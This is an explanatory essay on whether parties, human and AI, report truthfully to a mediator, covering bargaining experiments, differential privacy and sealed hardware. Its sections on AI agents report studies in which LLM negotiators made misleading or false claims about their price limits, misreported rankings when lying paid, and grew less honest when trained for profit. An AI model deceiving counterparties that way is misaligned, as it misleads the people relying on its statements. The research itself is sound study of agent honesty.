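Over many disputes, observers could check whether the mediator proposes an equal split in 56% of cases, an unequal one in 31% and nothing in 12.5%, as that rule implies. But matching these figures wouldn't prove that the mediator gave the larger share to strong parties rather than to favoured clients. *Marginal Reputation* (2024) examines situations like this, in which outsiders see a player's actions but not the private information behind them. Such a player can sometimes still earn full trust, for instance if it always takes higher actions after higher signals and its own interests favour doing so. This might cover a mediator that prefers to propose higher prices when the reports are higher, but not one that takes money to favour a client.

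A later version of Best and Quigley's paper, *Persuasion for the long run*, finds that when all feedback is public, keeping the adviser honest often requires punishing it even when it has done nothing wrong. Publishing only coarse summaries, as many online rating systems do, can avoid this. This suggests that a mediator's record should give totals over many cases instead of a verdict on each, which would also expose less about individual clients. But the totals would have to measure leaks. Client satisfaction may be a poor substitute, since participants in Anthropic's office market seemed not to notice when a weaker agent cost them money.

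## Do people and AI agents report more truthfully when they trust the channel?

In theory, parties who trust a mediator to keep their reports secret should report more truthfully and settle more disputes. Casella and colleagues tested both predictions with 144 people, mostly students at Columbia University and Barnard College, who played the dispute game for money. In one version, players told each other directly whether they were strong or weak, and then each demanded a share of the prize or walked out. In another, they reported privately to a computer that followed the theoretically best rule, which stayed on a screen in the laboratory throughout. In the last, they reported privately to another participant, who decided what to propose. Everyone played each version for 20 rounds, with a new random opponent each time. Each player had a one-in-two chance of being strong in half the sessions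 and a one-in-three chance in the other half.

| Who hears the report | Weak players who admit weakness (half strong) | Disputes settled (half strong) | Weak players who admit weakness (one third strong) | Disputes settled (one third strong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The opponent | 31% | 57% | 30% | 49% |
| A human mediator | 38% | 50% | 49% | 40% |
| The computer | 57% | 55% | 64% | 46% |
| The computer, in theory | 100% | 87.5% | 100% | 77.8% |

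Weak players were far more honest with the computer than with their opponent, but they did not settle more disputes. Strong players mostly told the truth to both the computer and their opponent. More than 80% of their messages were honest when half the players were strong, and more than 65% when one third were. Players stayed silent less than 15% of the time.

### Why more honesty did not settle more disputes

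When half the players are strong and all are honest, the computer makes no proposal in 12.5% of disputes. Given how often players actually claimed to be strong, that share would be about 20%. The other fights, in roughly 25% of disputes, happened because one side refused the proposal. Strong players who had reported honestly refused more than a third of the equal splits they were offered.

Strong players had good reason to refuse an equal split. The rule depends on complete honesty, and about four in ten weak players didn't admit their weakness. In theory, every strong player should then have refused every equal split, yet surprisingly many accepted. Accepting was only a small mistake, because given how players behaved on average, a strong player who was offered half could expect about 0.51 of the prize from fighting and 0.47 from accepting.

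Weak players made the opposite mistake. The same averages imply that an honest weak player could expect about 0.37 of the prize, and one who claimed strength about 0.34. So many others were claiming strength that one more false claim often left both sides without a proposal. Telling the computer the truth was therefore in a weak player's interest, as the truth-telling condition requires, but many still misreported.

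Casella and colleagues found that these mistakes were not random but cost players little. In the strong role, 93% of players lost less than 5% of what they could have earned, and in the weak role 64% did. Such small losses gave players little reason to improve, but together the mistakes prevented many settlements. Players' choices in other parts of the experiment gave little support to risk aversion as another explanation for why strong players accepted half.

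Another explanation is that the announced rule has many equilibria. In some, all players report honestly, while in others no weak player admits weakness, and the chance of a settlement varies just as widely. The parties can't tell from the announcement which equilibrium the others expect. In the sessions with even chances, only 5 of the 72 players always reported honestly and always accepted half when they were strong. Another 4 always reported honestly but always refused half.

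The sessions with fewer strong players used a more robust rule, under which a few lies don't make it worthwhile for honest players to refuse proposals. The computer still settled only 46% of disputes. Strong players caused many of the failures by claiming weakness or staying silent and then refusing what the computer proposed, which is the double deviation described earlier. They lost nothing by doing this, because a strong player gets as much from fighting a weak one as from an agreement, but the weak opponent got nothing instead of 0.3. Casella and colleagues suggest that strong players may have wanted to decide for themselves when to fight, rather than let the computer decide.

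### Was it secrecy that made people more honest?

The rise from 31% to 57% does not by itself show that people tell the truth when they trust a channel, because the computer did more than keep reports from the opponent. It also made false claims of strength risky, since two such claims often led to a fight. When players talked directly, nothing enforced this penalty. They could walk out, but they almost never did. Casella and colleagues proved that if nobody walks out, direct talk has no equilibrium in which everyone is honest. Players also named their own demands in one version and could only accept or refuse in the other.

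The sessions with fewer strong players make it doubtful that secrecy was the main cause. In those sessions, every proposal revealed what the other side had reported, and weak players could work this out from the rule on the screen. Yet their honesty rose by 34 percentage points, more than in the other sessions. As in the theory, the leak could do them little harm, because the proposal that revealed their report also offered the opponent a deal as good as fighting.

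The results with human mediators also suggest that secrecy wasn't all that mattered. These mediators announced no rule, so players couldn't reliably infer the opponent's report from a proposal, yet weak players were less honest with them than with the computer. Human mediators were also more lenient. In the sessions with even chances, they declined to make a proposal to 36% of pairs who both claimed strength, compared with the computer's 50%. Players may have treated a person and a machine differently for other reasons, so the comparison doesn't prove that the penalty caused the difference in honesty.

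### A cleaner test with one informed party

In *Mediated Talk*, Blume, Lai and Lim (2019) kept the bargaining the same and changed only how a message travelled. Their 456 participants, all students in Hong Kong, played 60 rounds as senders or receivers. The news was equally likely to be good or bad, and the sender learned which it was and sent a report. The receiver then acted as if the news were good, acted as if it were bad, or took a cautious middle course.

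A sender with bad news earned 130 points if the receiver was cautious, 80 if the receiver believed the news was good, and 10 if the receiver acted on the truth. When the message goes straight to the receiver, such a sender earns more by claiming good news than by admitting bad news and being believed. Receivers should therefore learn to ignore claims of good news and be cautious. This also hurts senders whose news really is good, because they earn 60 points instead of 110.

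In the other version, a computer always passed on reports of bad news unchanged, but changed reports of good news to bad news half the time. If senders are honest, a receiver who hears "bad" should think there is still a one in three chance that the news is good, and should be cautious. This makes it safe to admit bad news, because the receiver can't tell whether the computer changed the report. An honest sender with bad news then earns 130 every time, while one who lies earns either 80 or 130, for an average of 105.

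In the last ten rounds, human senders admitted bad news 12% of the time when they spoke directly to the receiver and 75% of the time when they went through the computer. In the first ten rounds, the figures were 39% and 79%. When speaking directly, people were more honest at first than the theory predicts and then learned to lie, while their honesty with the computer stayed about the same. A party that uses a mediator once may behave more like the players in the early rounds, when the difference between the channels was smaller.

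At the end of every round, the receiver also learned what the sender had originally reported. By then the receiver had already acted, and players were randomly matched again for the next round. Senders were willing to be honest despite this later disclosure. It could do more harm in a dispute between parties who will meet again.

The receivers gained less than they could have from the senders' honesty. In the last ten rounds, they acted as if the news were bad in 23% of the cases where the computer's message was "bad", although no belief about the sender's behaviour could justify this. Blume and colleagues suggest that about a fifth of the players treated the computer's messages as if they came straight from the sender. In both versions, receivers earned less on average than the 95 points they could have expected from ignoring every message and being cautious. So even when a mediator gets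 honest reports, the other side may misread its proposals.

The wording of messages can also undo the benefit of mediation. The published version of the experiment, *Mediated talk* by Blume, Lai and Lim (2023), found that mediation improved information sharing when the language of the messages fitted the computer's rule but not when it didn't. Several standard theories predict that the wording makes no difference. A sound rule explained in confusing terms could therefore lose much of its benefit.

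In an overview, Blume, Lai and Lim (2024) describe two related experiments. Chassang and Zehnder found that whistleblowers provided better information through a mediator than when asked directly. Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego let people commit in advance to a rule for revealing information, and found that stronger commitments generally made their messages more informative. But some people were "commitment blind" and acted as if they couldn't commit at all. Some parties might likewise ignore a mediator's commitment, however firm it is.

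### AI agents that are told the channel is secure

An AI agent can't inspect the machine it runs on, so it has to judge the security of a conversation from the text it receives. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) tested how agents do this. Each agent represented an inventor, and a buyer's agent asked it for the full technical details of an invention. The researchers ran each combination of ten models, ten inventions and four descriptions of the channel five times, for 2,000 runs in total.

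One description warned that messages "may be retained, observed, or leaked". Another said the agents were inside secure hardware that would delete everything if they made no deal. The other two made the same claim but also required the agent to run a security check before replying, which passed in one case and failed in the other. A separate model, Claude Opus 4.6, then scored how much of the invention the agent had disclosed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

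| Model | Warned of leaks | Told the channel is secure | Check passes | Check fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Average of all ten | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.09 |

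On average, an unsupported claim of security raised disclosure by about half, and a passing check added almost nothing, but the check's effect varied widely between models. Seven models disclosed more after a passing check than after the claim alone, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, which disclosed more than twice as much. Three disclosed less, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose scores fell by about 71%. At least half of these two models' replies after a passing check disclosed nothing.

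A failing check had a much more consistent effect. All ten models disclosed less than they did after the claim alone, and even less than when they had been warned of leaks. A mediator with secure technology might therefore gain little from proving to some agents that it is secure, while a check that failed by mistake could make nearly all of them disclose less.

The comparison between a passing and a failing check is the most reliable, because only the result of the check differed. The comparison between a passing check and the claim alone is less clear, because the check came with an extra tool and an order to use it, and either might have made an agent suspicious. All the agents had also read a summary of the economic argument for disclosing an invention inside secure hardware and withholding it elsewhere, so they may have been following that hint as well as judging the risk.

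None of the agents ran in secure hardware, and the checks returned made-up results. Bottazzi and Park consider this acceptable because an agent sees only text in either case. They also assume that an agent that discloses more trusts the channel's security more, which may not be true of every model. The score measures how much an agent withheld, not whether what it disclosed was true.

Even under these favourable conditions, few agents disclosed either everything or nothing, as the inventor in the earlier example does. GPT-5.2 disclosed more than half of the details after an explicit warning that they might leak, while Claude Opus 4.6 disclosed only a quarter after a passing check. A mediator that hears from several agents would struggle to tell whether a guarded report reflects the client's position or the model's general tendency to withhold details.

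Bottazzi and Park turned to this question after an experiment with Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and then move at the same time. They had AI players negotiate either in the usual way or in a channel that would protect their plans if they reached no agreement. Players with the protected channel formed fewer and weaker alliances, exchanged fewer messages and played more selfishly, although the researchers had expected secrecy to produce more alliances. They suspect that the players didn't recognise the protection they had. Their account gives no figures for this trial, so it is weaker evidence than the 2,000 runs. The private channel may also have suited players who preferred to keep their options open.

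### AI agents when lying pays

Trust in a channel matters less if an agent reports truthfully whatever it stands to gain. Experiments on matching show that AI agents often report truthfully only when doing so benefits them. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) had agents based on GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash rank their options in simulated job markets and admissions to high schools and nurseries. Five agents competed for five places, and the researchers ran 100 trials in each setting.

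Under a rule called deferred acceptance, an employer keeps the best applicant so far but can replace them if a better one applies. An applicant loses nothing by trying for a favourite first, so honesty is always a best strategy. On two sets of preferences that allowed a comparison with people, AI agents reported their rankings truthfully 95% of the time, while people in an earlier experiment did so about 55% of the time. When agents chose in a random order, which also makes honesty safe, they were truthful 99% to 100% of the time, compared with 40% to 60% in studies of people.

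Under the Boston mechanism, acceptances are final at each step. A student who ranks a popular school first and is rejected may find their second choice already full, so ranking a safer school first can be the better strategy. The agents were least truthful under this rule, and misreporting often got them a better place. Hoshino and colleagues conclude that rules under which lying can help may need more care when AI agents use them than when people do.

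The agents' truthfulness didn't always match their incentives. Under a rule called top trading cycles, where honesty is also always a best strategy, the Gemini agents were truthful only about 70% to 90% of the time. They were more truthful under a variant of deferred acceptance that can reward a lie. GPT-5.2 was less truthful when the researchers described the task as a job market than when they described it as a school or nursery admission, although the rules were the same.

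Some agents named the mechanism and its best strategy in their reasoning, although the instructions mentioned neither. They had presumably read about such mechanisms in training. If a mediator uses a mechanism of its own, agents may not know the best strategy and might make more mistakes. Each agent in the experiment also already knew everyone else's preferences, so none had anything to hide. The experiment therefore shows how agents respond to the reward for a report, but not how they respond to the risk that the report will leak.

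Agents do have something to hide in *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), in which a buyer and a seller bargain over cheap goods such as rice and soap. In each of up to six rounds, both sent a message and a price, and the midpoint rule settled the trade. The researchers ran 320 negotiations for each of five models and varied whether each side knew the other's limit or only the range it fell in. Another model, GPT-5.2, scored honesty on a scale from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (complete openness), with 2 for withholding information without lying.

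When only one side knew both limits, that side's average honesty score was between 1.01 and 1.26 for every model, close to the score for statements that are technically true but misleading. For example, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller who would have accepted $1.29 called $1.95 a fair price. Some agents also made false claims, such as a Claude Opus 4.7 seller who said its minimum was about $1 higher than it was. When neither side knew the other's limit, sellers misled more than buyers for all five models.

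The misleading claims didn't help much. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, a seller who knew the buyer's limit kept only 29% of the gain from trade, and the less informed buyer got 70%. The informed side did worse with all five models because it tended to give way to the other side's ambitious first price. A leak to such an opponent would do less harm than the theory suggests. The car sellers similarly failed to exploit a list of the buyer's priorities.

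Training can change that. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to earn as much as possible, but did not reward it for lying. In the conditions used for training, trained buyers lowered the price by about 45% of the available gain, and their honesty score fell by 0.35. Trained sellers also got better prices, and their honesty score fell by as much as 0.72. When the same model learned to play both roles against itself, it closed fewer deals, and the total gain fell by up to 14% of what was available.

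These agents were speaking directly to an opponent who could immediately use anything they revealed against them. They might be more open with a mediator, as the students in New York and Hong Kong were. But a company that trains its agent to win negotiations may also be training it to mislead a mediator, particularly if the mediator's proposal depends on the agent's report, as the midpoint price does.

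### Changing the leak rate

No experiment seems to have varied the stated probability that an AI mediator would leak people's reports and measured how the reports changed. Bottazzi and Park varied the evidence of security without stating a probability. Di Cagno and colleagues varied a stated probability of leakage, but what could leak was facts rather than reports, and there was no mediator.

Other tests have AI agents report to a central system but vary what they gain by misreporting. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) has six agents tell a platform how confident they are in their work. The platform selects two of them, and in some conditions the rules also reward accurate confidence. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) has a coordinator direct two exploring drones and tests whether one of them leaves out targets or falsifies their values when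 its interests differ from the group's. Researchers could adapt both designs by adding a known chance that a competitor sees the report.

The experiments with people suggest that the effect of a small leak might be hard to detect in such a study. Many weak players lied to Casella and colleagues' computer although this cost them about 0.03 of the prize, more than three times what a weak party would gain by lying at a λ of 0.1. If people generally ignore differences that small, a leak of this size would change few reports through its effect on expected earnings. It could still change many reports if merely mentioning a leak makes people wary, as the failed security check did with AI agents.

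## Can randomised proposals bring truthful reports back?

Even if a mediator deleted its files and never repeated what it was told in confidence, the seller could still infer from its proposal of 80 that the buyer had reported 100. To prevent that inference, the mediator must make its proposals depend less predictably on the reports. The computer in Blume and colleagues' experiment did this by altering some messages at random, and the best rule in the dispute game does it by proposing equal splits after different reports. But both rules rely on knowing how likely each type is and how the other side will respond. Differential privacy, which computer scientists developed for publishing statistics from confidential databases, does not require this knowledge.

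### A limit on what a proposal can reveal

For a mediator, differential privacy compares what could happen after two different reports from the same party, when everyone else's reports stay the same. Let M(r) be the mediator's random proposal after that party reports r. The mediator's rule is ε-differentially private if

Pr[M(r) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(r′) is in S]

for any two reports r and r′, any set S of possible proposals, and any reports from the others. A smaller ε means more privacy, and at zero the mediator ignores the report. At ε = 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105. If a buyer who reports 100 then has a 50% chance of seeing a proposal of 80, a buyer who reports 81 must have a chance of between 45% and 55%.

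This definition limits how much a party can gain by lying to avoid a leak, as Nissim, Orlandi and Smorodinsky (2011), in *Privacy-Aware Mechanism Design*, explain. Suppose the other side's response to a proposal can cost a party anything from 0 to H. Let T be the cost the party expects after a true report and F the cost it expects after a false one. Since no proposal becomes more than e^ε times as likely, the expected cost can't grow by more than that factor either, so T ≤ e^ε × F. It follows that

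T − F ≤ (e^ε − 1)F ≤ (e^ε − 1)H.

At ε = 0.1, lying can save the party at most 10.5% of H. The buyer who would lose 19 if the seller worked out its ceiling could save at most 2 by lying, about as much as when λ is one in ten. These limits hold however well the seller reasons and whatever it already knows about the buyer.

The bound covers only what the proposal reveals. Nissim and colleagues assume that encryption or some other method hides everything else, so the bound doesn't apply if a supervisor reads the private chats. The protection also weakens with each proposal, because the ε values add up (Pai and Roth, 2013, *Privacy and Mechanism Design*). After ten proposals at ε = 0.1, the total is 1 and the formula gives a bound of 1.72H, which is no limit because the loss from the leak can't exceed H.

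### Why privacy alone does not secure honesty

The same reasoning limits what a party can gain by shading its report to get a better price. If payoffs range from 0 to 1 and ε is at most 1, no lie gains more than 2ε. But Pai and Roth point out that a party then also gains at most 2ε by telling the truth instead of making any other report. A party with even a slight reason to hide the truth may therefore lie.

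Xiao (2012), in *Is Privacy Compatible with Truthfulness?*, gives an example in which that reason is privacy. A town asks its residents where they live along a road and builds a hospital at the median location. Nobody can bring the hospital closer by lying. Someone who lives east of it could move it only by claiming to live west of it, which would move it further away. Xiao added random noise to the number of residents at each point before finding the median. He proved that this rule is differentially private, apart from a tiny chance of failure, and still gives nobody a reason to lie.

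Suppose the town also publishes the noisy counts for other agencies to use. The rule remains private and truthful in the usual senses. But if almost everyone lives at one end of a long road, one resident's report has almost no chance of moving the hospital, and that chance shrinks exponentially as the population grows. The amount the counts reveal about that resident doesn't shrink in the same way. A resident who cares even slightly about privacy is therefore better off claiming to live at the popular end. A mediator that published noisy totals of its clients' confidences could give them the same reason to lie.

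Xiao assumes that people lose no privacy if their answers don't depend on the truth. Nissim and colleagues question this with an example in which Alice asks Bob whether he wants rye or wholewheat bread. By Xiao's measure, Bob gives up his privacy if he answers truthfully and keeps it if he flips a coin. But if Alice thinks he is equally likely to prefer either and doesn't know how he chose his answer, she can't tell which he did. Nissim and colleagues therefore assume only that the loss of privacy lowers a person's utility by at most v × ε, where v measures how much that person cares about privacy.

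They then make sure that people lose more by lying than they can gain. In their example, a publisher asks readers to name their favourite magazine and gives each a free copy of the one they name, without anyone learning which it was. A reader who lies gains at most vε but loses at least g by getting the wrong magazine, so readers are honest if ε is below g/v. If g is $1 and v is $5, ε must be below 0.2. With two magazines and an ε of 0.1, the chance that the poll picks one that is more than 100 votes behind is at most 0.7%.

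Some readers may care too much about privacy for this to work, so the poll excludes anyone whose v is above a threshold. Reporting a high v could suggest that a reader has something to hide, but the privacy guarantee covers that report too.

A mediator between a buyer and a seller can't easily offer a secret reward of this kind, because the seller sees the price the buyer pays. Nissim and colleagues also describe a more general method that punishes lies. With a small probability δ, the mechanism ignores the reports and picks an outcome at random, then makes each person act as if their report were true. In a sale, it might pick a price of 85 and stop a buyer who had reported 70 from buying. A mediator could refuse to propose that trade, but it couldn't stop the parties from trading without it.

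The method also needs very large groups. Honesty is best for everyone whose v is below the threshold v* if

(v* + 4)ε ≤ δg / (number of possible outcomes).

Suppose payoffs range from −1 to 1, v* is 1, g is 0.1, there are ten possible outcomes, and the mechanism picks an outcome at random 5% of the time. Then ε can be at most 0.0001. Because each report has so little influence, the paper's guarantee of a good outcome is vacuous until several hundred thousand people take part.

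The mechanisms in *Truthful Mechanisms for Agents that Value Privacy* (Chen, Chong and colleagues, 2012) need neither a separate reward nor a punishment. The paper assumes that a party loses little privacy from an outcome that would have been almost as likely whatever the party reported. Its simplest rule, for an election between two candidates, adds random noise to the margin before declaring a winner. Suppose that a voter's privacy loss is at most c under any result, and that the voter gains g if the preferred candidate wins.

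For any given noise, a lie that doesn't change the winner achieves nothing, because the result is the same and reveals just as much. If a lie does change the winner, the voter loses g, while the harm to their privacy differs by at most 2c between the two results. Voters are therefore honest if g is at least 2c. This also holds when one side is far ahead, as in Xiao's town, because a vote that rarely changes the winner also reveals very little on average. But the mechanism must announce only the winner, not the tally.

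### Two parties and a thousand

Chen and colleagues' condition for honesty is the same for two voters as for a thousand, but the quality of the decision is very different. Suppose two parties privately tell a mediator whether they prefer plan A or plan B, and the mediator uses an ε of 0.1. If both switched from A to B, the chance that it proposes A could fall by a factor of at most e^0.2, or 1.22. A rule that treats the two plans alike can therefore propose the plan both parties want at most 1.22 times as often as the other plan, which means at most 55% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

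Now suppose 1,000 parties report, 550 for A and 450 for B. The mediator adds a random whole number to the margin of 100. Each step away from zero is less likely by a factor of α = e^(−ε/2), which uses half of ε because one switched report changes the margin by two. The mediator proposes the less popular plan with probability

α^101 / (1 + α) = 0.3%.

Each report has the same protection as before, but the mediator almost always makes the right choice. If the reports were 510 to 490, it would choose wrongly 18% of the time, though the wrong choice would disappoint only 20 more people than the right one.

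Two parties could accept a higher ε if they cared much more about the outcome than about a leak. But in the machine example, the buyer would gain 20 from the deal and could lose 19 if its report leaked. Suppose the right plan is worth 20 to each party and each loses at most (e^ε − 1) × 19 from exposure. Chen and colleagues' condition then allows e^ε to be as high as 1.53. Even then, the probability that the mediator chooses the plan both parties want would be at most 70%.

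In the dispute game, an ε of 0.1 would be worse than open talk. A strong party offered half the prize would think its opponent at least 47.5% likely to be weak, so it would expect at least 0.516 from fighting and would refuse the offer. Two strong parties would therefore never settle. A strong and a weak party would settle only if the strong one got the larger share, which the mediator could arrange at most 55% of the time. The overall chance of peace would be at most 52%, compared with 80% under open talk and 87.5% under the best rule with a discreet mediator.

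Differential privacy has such large drawbacks here because it protects every report from every possible inference. The best dispute rule lets a proposal reveal a report when this does no harm. Between two parties, a targeted rule like this is usually better if the mediator knows enough about their situation to design one.

In large groups, a mediator can also give each party advice that depends heavily on its own report, as long as the advice to everyone else hardly changes. Kearns, Pai and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Mediators in Large Games*, call this joint differential privacy. A navigation app, for example, has to give a driver directions to the right destination, but that driver's request should barely affect anyone else's route. This doesn't help a buyer and a seller who both receive the same price.

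Kearns and colleagues proved that such a mediator can make both honesty and obedience nearly optimal. If its advice is usually close to an equilibrium, meaning that nobody could gain much by changing only their own action, then

largest gain from lying, disobeying or both ≤ η + U(ε + β + δ).

Here η is the limit on what anyone could gain by ignoring the advice, U is the largest possible payoff, β is the chance that this limit is exceeded, and δ is a small allowance for failures of privacy. For games such as traffic routing, in which each person's payoff depends on how many others choose the same road, they constructed a mediator that meets these conditions. Its guaranteed error is roughly inversely proportional to the fourth root of the number of players, so cutting the error to a tenth takes about 10,000 times as many players.

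Without the noise, a person can gain by lying even in a large group. In an example from Pai and Roth, a mediator asks 1,001 people whether they prefer the beach or the mountains, then sends everyone to the place the minority prefers. Suppose 501 prefer the mountains, so everyone goes to the beach and each mountain lover gets a payoff of 5. If one of them had claimed to prefer the beach, mountain lovers would have been the minority, everyone would have gone to the mountains, and the liar would have got 10. Noise prevents this by making any single report very unlikely to change the result.

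*Private Pareto Optimal Exchange* (2014) examines people who swap goods, as the two sisters could have swapped peel and juice. Under joint differential privacy, no rule can leave everyone at least as well off as before and also come close to finding all the beneficial swaps, however large the group. This becomes possible under a weaker standard that protects each person from any other individual, but not from several who pool what they know. By contrast, the recommendations in *Mechanism Design in Large Games* (Kearns, Pai and colleagues, 2012) reveal little about a person even to a group of others who collude.

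A mediator with only two parties could still hide their reports among those from past cases. *Private Learning in Bilateral Trade* (2026) studies a broker that learns from earlier traders what price to offer, then posts one price that both sides can accept or refuse. Existing learning methods make some of those traders' data easy to recover, so the paper designs differentially private ones. An AI mediator that learns from its own cases could use these methods to protect former clients. But a price based on past cases can't adapt to the current parties. If the broker posts 80, a buyer who would pay 75 and a seller with a cost of 60 miss a profitable trade.

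### Randomised offers in a simulation

These results are mathematical, and nobody seems to have tested whether people or AI agents are more honest with a differentially private mediator. In *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation*, Barkha Rani of Apple tested the related question of whether noise in a buyer's offers can hide its budget. She simulated 3,000 negotiations with budgets between $2,000 and $8,000. Without noise, the buyer's offers rose along a fixed curve and reached its budget in the last round. With noise, the buyer varied its early offers more than its later ones.

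Three machine-learning programs estimated the budget from the offers, their timing and the outcome. An estimate counted as correct if it was within about $300 of the actual budget. Always guessing the middle of the range would be correct about 10% of the time.

| | Fixed offers | Randomised offers |
|---|---|---|
| Budget inferred correctly | 82–83% | 33–40% |
| Negotiations that reached agreement | 97.0% | 90.4% |
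| Price as a share of the buyer's budget | 89.0% | 90.8% |

Negotiations also took 43% longer with noise. Rani treats the higher price as a slight improvement, but a buyer with a $5,000 budget would pay $90 more. Quadrupling the noise lowered the programs' average accuracy to 26.5%, with little further loss of agreements.

The programs had trained only on fixed offers, so some of the drop may have occurred because they were unprepared for the noise. Rani therefore tested a neural network that adapted to the randomised offers. It was right 34.1% of the time, compared with 32.5% for the version that didn't adapt. This suggests that the protection doesn't depend entirely on the attacker being unprepared, but the test covered only one attacker, which was limited to observing. A real seller could also choose its own offers to test how far the buyer would go.

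The formal privacy guarantee is very weak at these settings. By the paper's formula, ε is 20 for the last round alone, which would allow the probability of an offer to change by a factor of nearly 500 million. Rani acknowledges that the total ε can be large and relies on the attackers' measured accuracy as practical evidence of protection.

That evidence has a gap, which the paper partly acknowledges. When noise pushes an offer above the buyer's budget, the agent lowers it to exactly the budget, so a seller may notice that the offers never pass a certain figure. The privacy proof assumes that the agent caps offers at a public ceiling at or above the budget, but the experiments capped them at the budget itself. In the last round, the offer before noise already equals the budget, so the agent offers exactly its budget whenever the noise is upward, which is half the time. A seller who knew this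 could treat a last-round offer as the budget and be exactly right about half the time, more often than the adaptive attacker was. Rani didn't report testing this strategy.

A public ceiling would close this gap, but the agent would then sometimes offer more than its client could pay. A differentially private mediator faces the same conflict when it proposes prices. If it never proposes more than 70 to a buyer who reports 70, it can never propose more than 70 to a buyer who reports 100, because e^ε times zero is zero. To use the higher report at all, it must sometimes propose prices that the buyer with the lower ceiling will refuse.

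## Can the mediator be made unable to leak?

Random noise can keep a seller from working out a buyer's report from the price, but it doesn't help if someone at the mediation company reads the buyer's private chat. Possible safeguards against that include running the mediator inside sealed hardware, splitting the reports so that no single mediator can read them, and relying on law and contract.

Promises of secrecy have failed before. Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski (2026), in *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure*, retell how the poet Goethe tried to find out what a publisher would pay for the right to publish one of his poems. He gave his lawyer a secret minimum price and asked the publisher for a bid. If the bid was at least the minimum, the publisher would pay only the minimum, so it had no reason to bid less than the poem was worth to it. But the lawyer leaked the minimum, which let the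 publisher bid exactly that amount, so Goethe could not learn from the bid how much more the publisher would have paid.

### A sealed room that forgets

Some computer chips can run a program in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the machine's owner should not be able to read. The chip also issues a signed statement, called an attestation, identifying the program that is running. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) uses such hardware to help Arrow's inventor, who must describe an idea to sell it but may lose it by doing so.

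In the model, an idea is worth ω if the inventor and an investor develop it together, and αω if the inventor develops it alone. Each side sends an AI agent into the protected area. The investor gives its agent a budget, and the inventor's agent describes the idea. If both agents accept a price, the program releases the payment to the inventor and the idea to the investor. If either refuses, the program deletes everything.

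The investor can no longer take the idea without paying, so the agents only have to divide the gain from working together. If they split it equally, the price is

αω + ½(ω − αω) = ½(1 + α)ω.

The inventor in the earlier example could earn 20 alone. If the idea is worth 80 with the investor's help, α is 0.25 and the price is 50. Without the hardware, the inventor would reveal nothing and earn 20.

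In the setup Bottazzi and Park describe, both sides receive the agreement but no transcript if they reach a deal, and nothing if they don't. With ordinary agents that keep logs, both sides could read every message in either case.

Software that provably forgets might also weaken the ratchet effect, which leads buyers to hide a high valuation from a seller they will meet again. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) describes a shop that sees the same customer on two days. The customer's valuation is the same on both days and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A shop that remembers charges 0.3 on the first day, but only customers with a valuation of at least 0.6 buy, because they know that buying will raise the next day's price to 0.6. The shop earns 0.45 on average over the two days. A shop that forgets the customer overnight charges 0.5 each day and earns 0.5, so the seller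 has its own reason to pay for forgetting. In this example, however, the customer's average gain falls from 0.325 to 0.25, because the shop no longer starts with a low price.

Deletion protects an idea better than it protects a price limit. The investor could exploit the idea only outside the protected area, but a seller's agent that sees the buyer's ceiling of 100 can demand 99 while still inside the area, before the program deletes anything. Stephenson and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the agents split the gain equally. To protect price limits, the hardware would have to run a separate mediator program that takes a report from each agent and shows neither agent the other's report.

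### How valuable a secret can the hardware protect?

Stephenson and colleagues don't assume that any one machine is safe. They spread the idea over machines from several providers and encrypt it so that any k providers together can recover it, while a smaller group learns nothing. Suppose k providers conspire to steal an idea worth ω and share the proceeds equally. Each break-in has an independent probability p of detection, and a single detection costs every conspirator C. They all escape with probability (1 − p)^k, so the theft doesn't pay if

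(1 − p)^k × ω/k ≤ [1 − (1 − p)^k] × C.

Rearranging gives the largest value that the scheme can protect:

ω ≤ Φ = kC[1 − (1 − p)^k] / (1 − p)^k.

If p is 0.5 and k is 3, the conspirators escape detection one time in eight, and Φ = 3C × (7/8) / (1/8) = 21C. This follows the paper's final formula and appendix, which use the chance of detecting at least one break-in. An intermediate line instead uses p^k, the chance of detecting every break-in, which would give only 0.43C.

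An inventor whose idea is worth more than Φ reveals only a part worth Φ and keeps the rest. If Φ were 48 in the example, the inventor would sell that part for 30 and earn 8 from the remaining 32, for a total of 38. This assumes that the inventor can divide the idea into parts that are useful separately.

A detection probability of one half is generous. For a more realistic estimate, Stephenson and colleagues set p at 0.5% and assume that conspiracies are easier to detect than separate break-ins. With five providers, any three of which can recover the secret, Φ is then 0.138C. They put C at $7.5 billion, assuming that a detected theft would destroy a provider's whole business in secure hardware, so the scheme could protect about $1 billion. If conspiracies were no easier to detect, it could protect about $340 million.

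These sums far exceed the stakes in most mediations, but a single break-in might expose many clients. If conspirators can steal 10,000 confidences at once and face only one penalty, Φ must exceed the combined value of all 10,000.

The formula also assumes that the thief is a company with a business to lose. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that defeated the protection on recent Intel and AMD servers with equipment that cost under $1,000, although it required physical access to the machine. An attacker could forge the attestation and pass off an unprotected program as a sealed one. In one of the systems attacked, a dishonest operator could have profited without detection, which would make p, and therefore Φ, zero.

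Intel and AMD consider such attacks outside what their chips are meant to prevent. Chuang and colleagues say users are turning to checks that a machine is in a trusted data centre. That is a sensible precaution, but the parties then have to trust whoever runs the data centre, which the hardware was meant to make unnecessary.

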